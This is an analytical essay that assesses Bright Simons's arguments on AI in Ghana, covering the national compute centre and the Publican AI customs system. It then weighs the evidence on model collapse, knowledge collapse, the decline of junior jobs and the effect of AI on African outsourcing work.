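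Simons may overestimate how much the price of electricity matters. An AI chip and its cooling use around 11,000 kilowatt-hours a year, so paying 11 cents per kilowatt-hour instead of 4 adds nearly 800 dollars a year, while the chip itself costs about 6,000 dollars a year if it lasts five years. Unreliable power is a bigger worry, because a chip loses value just as fast when it sits idle. His question about local software is even better, and it fits his theory, since a government can pay for a system and still fail to get its own departments to use it.

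The minister, Samuel Nartey George, reasonably replies that the centre will make local researchers and businesses less reliant on foreign suppliers (*Phase I of Ghana's AI data centre to be completed*, 2026). A country might sensibly pay extra to keep health and security records at home. But the public can't judge whether the extra cost is worthwhile until the government publishes the figures. In April, Tech Labari's *Ghana Announced a $250 Million AI Compute Center. The Details Are Scarce* found no funding breakdown or technical specifications.

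Simons also sees gains in foreign technology that ordinary people can easily pick up. At the same forum, according to *Bright Simons Urges Policymakers to Remove Barriers to Digital Technology* (2026), he praised Ghanaians who had built up businesses with WhatsApp, online maps and YouTube without formal training. American companies own WhatsApp and YouTube and also make widely used online maps. He wanted policymakers to concentrate on removing barriers to using such tools.

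### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers set during training, so anyone with suitable computers can download and run it. DeepSeek became known for such models. The developer can't switch off a copy that someone else is running, which removes one of the main dangers of relying on a foreign supplier.

Cheap, capable open-weight models support Simons's low ranking of algorithms. If every bank and ministry can have a good model for the cost of running it, the advantage goes to those with useful records and willing partners. Such models also weaken the case for spending 10 billion cedis on a Ghanaian DeepSeek. The government could adapt a published model to its own records and keep both on computers in Ghana, which would address the worry about confidential information at far lower cost.

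Free models that users can run on their own machines count against Simons's 2023 forecast. A hospital that runs one doesn't need to sell its data to an AI company, and free models limit what the companies can charge. AI that writes software could also make the technical part of an integration much cheaper, for a start-up in Accra as much as for Google. The legal part would remain, because even if a model might take only an afternoon to write the code that connects a clinic to an insurer, the two would still have to agree on who pays for a disputed claim. Ghana would also still depend on imported chips and on foreign labs' willingness to publish their next model.

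### Publican AI

Ghana's customs service offers a small test of the theory, although this application is not Simons's own. Since early 2026 the revenue authority has used Publican AI to compare the values on import declarations with global trade databases and flag those that look wrong (allAfrica, *Africa's AI Governance Gap*, 2026). *All you need to know about Ghana's Publican AI System* (Akenteng, 2026) reports that the system works alongside ICUMS, the existing customs platform, and became compulsory for all import clearances on 12 March.

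Tech Labari's *Controversy Brewing at Ghana's Ports After Integration of a Controversial AI Platform* explains that customs officers may not accept a value lower than the software's without a central review. If an importer declares goods at 10,000 dollars and the software values similar goods at 15,000, the importer owes duty on 15,000 unless they can prove the lower price.

Nunoo (2026), in *Publican AI increases assessed customs collections by $300m*, reports more than 300 million dollars in extra assessed duties between the pilot and 17 July, an increase of 17.5%. The system had analysed about 366,000 declarations and flagged 24% of them, so the gain is roughly 3,400 dollars per flagged declaration. Assessed duties are not the same as collected revenue. Graphic Online's *AI boosts customs revenue by $100m monthly* (2026) reports that, according to the revenue authority in September, monthly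 customs revenue had risen by about 100 million dollars since April. The extra assessments don't easily explain that rise, because March accounted for 73 million of the 300 million, which leaves at most about 65 million a month for April to mid-July. Something else, perhaps a rise in imports, probably helped.

The case fits Simons's ranking fairly well. Trade databases are not new, and comparing two prices doesn't require a sophisticated algorithm. The software became powerful when the authority connected it to every declaration and ordered officers to treat its figure as a minimum. But a single party sets the terms, which makes this a monocentric link by his definitions, so the case doesn't support his higher hopes for polycentric links.

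A link with the banks might add more. According to government figures reported by Tech Labari, banks sent over $127 billion out of the country from 2020 to 2025, while importers declared only $52 billion worth of goods. Nobody could see that gap from customs records alone. Part of it must be payment for services, which never pass through a port, so finding the fraud would require matching individual transfers to shipments.

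Importers' objections point to other missing links. World Trade Organization rules start from the price the buyer paid, and critics say a minimum set by software reverses this approach. Critics also can't see how the software reaches its figures. An opinion article in The Ghana Report argues that the software should only flag cases for human review, that bank records should be able to prove an importer's price, and that the training data should include Ghana's own customs records and regional prices. The Importers and Exporters Association supports the system but wants a time limit on appeals, because goods build up port charges during a dispute. In 2019, Simons found that Ghana's payment system also lacked arbitration, among other things. Without arbitration, an importer who did get a bargain may find it cheaper to pay the extra duty than to prove the software wrong.

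## Will AI replace workers, and what knowledge would be lost if it did?

Publican AI took some decisions away from Ghana's customs officers but left them in their jobs. Ten years earlier, Simons had predicted that AI would not replace most workers, and he was more optimistic then about how it would help them. By 2026 he feared that employers were cutting the junior jobs in which people learn, and that AI itself would eventually get worse as a result.

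### The 2016 forecast

In 2016 many people worried about an estimate by two Oxford researchers, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, that 47% of American jobs were at risk from automation. Simons replied that automation tends to fail when companies use it to get around people. Supporters of self-service checkouts had promised to save shoppers 500,000 hours of queuing, but a University of Leicester study linked the machines to shoplifting and aggressive behaviour. Office software also had a poor record. One consulting firm found that only 12% of companies were fully satisfied with their automation programmes, and another firm found that 75% of projects to install enterprise resource planning software, which runs a company's orders, stock and accounts, had failed. The usual explanation was a poor fit between the software and the staff.

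He also pointed out that the United States had nearly 5.8 million unfilled jobs. He thought both the failed projects and the skills shortages were worst in the middle of the labour market, among workers who were neither unskilled nor highly specialised. He therefore expected modest AI systems that would help these workers do more. A nurse could perform a wider range of imaging tests, for example, and an average food technologist could run more varied experiments. Companies with more adaptable staff would try new kinds of business and create more jobs.

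All the evidence for this came from rich countries, and Simons limited the forecast to the "near horizon" because he regarded predictions more than two decades ahead as science fiction. The reasoning has gaps even within those limits. Failed projects show that the software of the time was bad at replacing people, but later software may be much better. If each nurse can do more tests, a hospital may hire fewer nurses unless demand for tests grows enough to keep them all busy.

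The forecast has nevertheless held up fairly well in the United States. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found no widespread job losses from AI in payroll records covering millions of workers up to June 2026. Employment in their sample had grown by about 6% since November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of jobs. Young workers did much worse, which Simons did not foresee in 2016.

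### The Social Edge Paradox

Simons set out his darker argument in The Ideas Letter in April 2026. It has three steps:

1. A language model's abilities reflect the social complexity of the civilisation whose writing it learned from.
2. Using AI reduces that complexity. People hand their thinking to a tool (cognitive offloading), their work becomes more alike, and employers cut junior jobs that involve a lot of contact with other people.
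3. AI therefore weakens the source of its own abilities, and does so because it is successful. Simons calls this the Social Edge Paradox.

He supports the first step with a thought experiment in which a modern language model is trained on every text in Egypt and Mesopotamia in 3000 BC. Simons says the model could predict floods and draft official letters but would not understand the syllogism, a form of logical deduction that the Greeks had yet to describe. More models of the same kind are then trained on the writings of Athens in 300 BC, on those of Rome, Baghdad and Florence in later centuries, and finally on the modern internet. Each model would be smarter than the last, although the technology had not changed. Simons attributes the improvement to the new ways people had found to solve problems together, from the Greek agora to the scientific society.

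His claim that training data doesn't explain a model's ability is odd here, because the training data is the only thing he changes. The later civilisations also left far more text and inherited many of the earlier ones' discoveries, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a society's complexity from the effects of these other differences. A model also learns only from what people record, so a market where traders do most of their business in spoken Twi gives it almost nothing to learn from, even though that market may be as socially complex as an internet forum.

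Later in the essay, Simons takes a more moderate position. He accepts that a model's design, size and computing power all matter, but says they will stop producing progress if human interaction becomes too limited. This claim is easier to defend, and it is enough to support the paradox.

### Sameness and cognitive offloading

Simons begins the essay with an experiment on storytelling. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people in Britain to write eight-sentence stories for young readers. Some could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, others for up to five, and the rest had no AI. All of them wrote their own stories, which 600 other people then rated.

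Access to five ideas from AI raised the stories' ratings by 8.1% for novelty and 9% for usefulness, which included how publishable a story was. Less creative writers gained the most. But the stories by people with access to AI were more alike, by less than one point on a 100-point scale, or about 9% to 11% of the range among stories written without AI.

Simons describes the result correctly, though he says the researchers called it a tragedy of the commons. They called it a "social dilemma" and cited the essay that made "tragedy of the commons" famous. The effect is small and the stories were very short, but other researchers have found similar effects. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) lists several such studies, including one in which essays by people added two to eight times as much variety as essays by GPT-4.

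The sameness may be partly avoidable. Doshi and Hauser's software sent GPT-4 the same request for every writer with the same topic. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended the experiment with plots from ten different AI personas, and its findings suggest that the sameness may come from giving everyone the same AI with the same set-up. However, most people probably won't bother to change the set-up.

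Simons relies on *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) for his discussion of cognitive offloading. Researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 319 people who used AI at work at least once a week. Each described three tasks, which gave 936 usable examples. The workers said they had thought critically in 555 of these, or 59%.

Simons's figure of 40% of tasks done without critical thinking is therefore about right, but he goes too far when he says the researchers "documented the automation of thought". They relied on workers' own reports and had no comparable figure for the same tasks done without AI. Some of the tasks may have needed little thought anyway. Workers who trusted the AI more reported less critical thinking, and those who were confident in their own skills reported more, but a single survey can't show whether trust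 or confidence caused the difference. If skill does lead people to check the AI's work, Simons has more reason to worry about how beginners will become skilled.

### Model collapse and knowledge collapse

Model collapse is the loss of rare and varied content when developers train models repeatedly on text from other models. Rare content disappears first because a model's output can omit it by chance, and after enough rounds only common content is left. Suppose a fact appears in one sentence out of 10,000, and a model generates 5,000 sentences to train its successor. There is about a 61% chance that none of them will contain the fact, and a successor trained only on those sentences can't recover it.

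In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) showed this with a small language model. They trained it on Wikipedia text, then trained each new version on the previous version's output. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails.

Simons leaves out the study's more reassuring result. In one version of the experiment, the team kept none of the original text, but in another they mixed a random 10% of it back in at each generation and found "only minor degradation". Their mathematical proof also assumes that each generation learns only from the one before, but AI companies have no reason to throw away the human text they already hold.

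This also weakens his comparison of human text to a reservoir that AI is draining. He cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that developers will exhaust the stock of about 300 trillion tokens between 2026 and 2032. But training on a book doesn't use it up. Developers would have no more old text to add, so models might improve more slowly or have less information about recent events, but they would keep the information they already had.

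Simons's most misleading claim is that making AI information slightly cheaper left public beliefs "2.3 times further from ground truth". The figure comes from a computer simulation of 25 people in Peterson (2024), *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, not from a measurement of the public's beliefs. The simulated people could pay full price for a sample from the whole range of knowledge, or less for an AI sample from roughly the middle half. When the AI sample was 20% cheaper, the group's beliefs after nine generations were 0.22 away from the truth on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.09 at equal prices. The figure of 2.3 is the ratio of the two unrounded distances.

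The simulation helps show when collapse might happen, but the number depends heavily on its assumptions. If the AI covers most of the range and leaves out only very unusual knowledge, the effect is minimal. The damage also stops growing if no new generations mistake the narrowed picture for the whole.

A better theoretical case for Simons comes from a paper he doesn't cite. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) built a mathematical model in which people who work out their own problems also add a little to what everyone knows. Good AI advice saves them the effort, so they add less. If people cut their effort sharply and the AI is accurate enough, shared knowledge can eventually vanish even though everyone still gets good personal advice. This resembles the Social Edge Paradox, except that the harm is to people's shared knowledge instead of to future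 AI. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) rightly stresses that the result is conditional. Under different assumptions, capable AI and plentiful shared knowledge coexist, and nobody yet knows which assumptions are more realistic.

### Junior jobs

Simons has stronger evidence on young workers. He cites the 2025 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which found a 13% relative decline in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. The 2026 revision uses a simpler measure and puts the gap at 19%, up from 15% a year earlier. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment in this age group fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the others, so employment in the exposed occupations is 19% lower than if it had kept pace (89/110 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Companies have mostly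 hired fewer beginners rather than dismissing those they already employed.

AI is probably responsible for at least some of this, but it may not be responsible for all of it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown cause and effect. The gap shrinks when they take education into account, and it is larger in their payroll data than in national surveys. Some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT. But higher interest rates and remote work don't explain the gap, and the losses are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them work.

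The revision also supports Simons's distinction between kinds of knowledge. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the revision, reports that young people lost ground in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers gained in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge. Simons worries that companies are now cutting the kind of junior job in which today's experts acquired their tacit knowledge. Confirming this would take many years, because a shortage of experts would appear only when the present ones retire.

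He therefore advises employers to hire more people into jobs where they interact often and AI helps them learn. He also thinks companies underestimate how much AI depends on older software and on the people who understand it. He cites a hiring boom for specialists in COBOL, a programming language from 1959. This resembles his 2016 view that automation fails when it bypasses people.

His own comparison with a commons exposes a problem with this advice. An employer pays to train beginners, but a competitor can hire them once they are good. Any benefit to future AI models is shared even more widely. If each employer gains by cutting junior jobs and everyone loses as a result, urging employers to be far-sighted is unlikely to be enough. Subsidised apprenticeships or an industry training fund would address the problem more directly. Simons believes employers who follow his advice will do better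 in the long run, but the only company he names as having changed course is IBM, and he gives no results from it.

### Learning from tasks with checkable answers

Models now learn from more than human writing. In reinforcement learning, a developer might give a model a maths problem or a programming task and let it try many times. An automatic check identifies the successful attempts, and training makes the model more likely to work that way again. Kaplan (2026) says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this stage teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code.

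Reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining, the first stage of training. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Like the models in Microsoft's diagnosis tests, they shared a source of human writing but were not equally able. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published on the same day as Simons's essay, found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

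Pretraining has not slowed down either. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined 13 OpenAI models for the evaluation group METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. However, the test text came from OpenAI's own code, so the result shows little about how well models follow a political argument. The speedup may also just reflect OpenAI fixing a two-year failure to scale up pretraining, as the pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform*. Even so, such a rapid improvement would be surprising if a shortage of good human text were already holding models back.

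Simons can reply that these successes are in tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as proofs, which isn't possible when a manager decides whether to trust a supplier or two political parties seek a lasting compromise. He cites a Harvard experiment in which management consultants using GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer on a problem that needed judgement the model lacked. Simons gives this as a 19% drop in performance.

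He can also argue that keeping human text in the mix will become harder than it sounds. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for a list of the best films and then writes the article unaided. Software that screens out AI text would let the article through, even though its substance came from ChatGPT.

Simons expects a "gentle, almost imperceptible narrowing" over the long run, so a few years of rapid progress don't refute him. But almost any evidence is compatible with a decline that slow, and he doesn't say what would change his mind. Researchers could track whether people's writing on the same questions becomes less varied, and whether models improve more slowly at judgement than at mathematics. If neither had happened by the late 2030s, the paradox would look mistaken.

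### Jobs in Africa

Simons makes no argument specific to Africa in the 2026 essay, so applying it to African jobs is an inference. The direct threat looks smaller in Africa than in rich countries. In 2025 the International Labour Organization estimated that about 11% of workers in low-income countries were in occupations with some exposure to generative AI, against 34% in high-income countries. Clerical jobs were the most exposed. Exposure means that AI could do some of a job's tasks, and the organisation expects AI to change more jobs than it eliminates. Many Africans farm or trade informally, and a chatbot can do little of that work. But salaried office jobs are scarce in most African countries, so losing even a small number would be harmful.

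Outsourced office work is especially vulnerable. Call centres and back offices in countries such as Kenya and South Africa serve foreign companies, often handling routine enquiries and paperwork that AI does well. The research firms Caribou and Genesis Analytics estimated in 2025 that AI could automate about 40% of the tasks in Africa's outsourcing industry by 2030. The share of jobs lost could be much lower if cheaper services attract more customers. The American payroll figures aren't enough to predict these losses, because they don't cover African workers or an industry so dependent on foreign clients.

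If Simons is right about entry-level jobs, workers would lose on-the-job learning as well as wages. A graduate in a Nairobi call centre may learn how to calm an angry customer and how a foreign insurer works, and may later manage a team or start a company. A rich country that stops hiring beginners can rely on its many experienced workers for some years, but a country with few experienced professionals would run short of them sooner.

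When work is outsourced, the savings from automation and the loss of training can also fall in different countries. If a London bank saves money by replacing a Nairobi call centre with a chatbot, Kenya loses the training those jobs provided, and its government would find it hard to make the bank pay for that. The size of the loss would depend on the job. Someone who reads from a script all day, or labels data for an AI company, may pick up little tacit knowledge, so the case for protecting that kind of job rests mostly on the income it provides.

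Simons's 2016 argument suggests a better outcome. The clinical officers in Nairobi who made fewer diagnostic errors with AI Consult resemble the nurse he imagined. Similarly, an outsourcing company could use AI to help its junior staff handle complicated insurance claims and win work that now goes to more expensive countries. But the company would have to persuade foreign clients to pay for better service when a chatbot could provide the old service for less.
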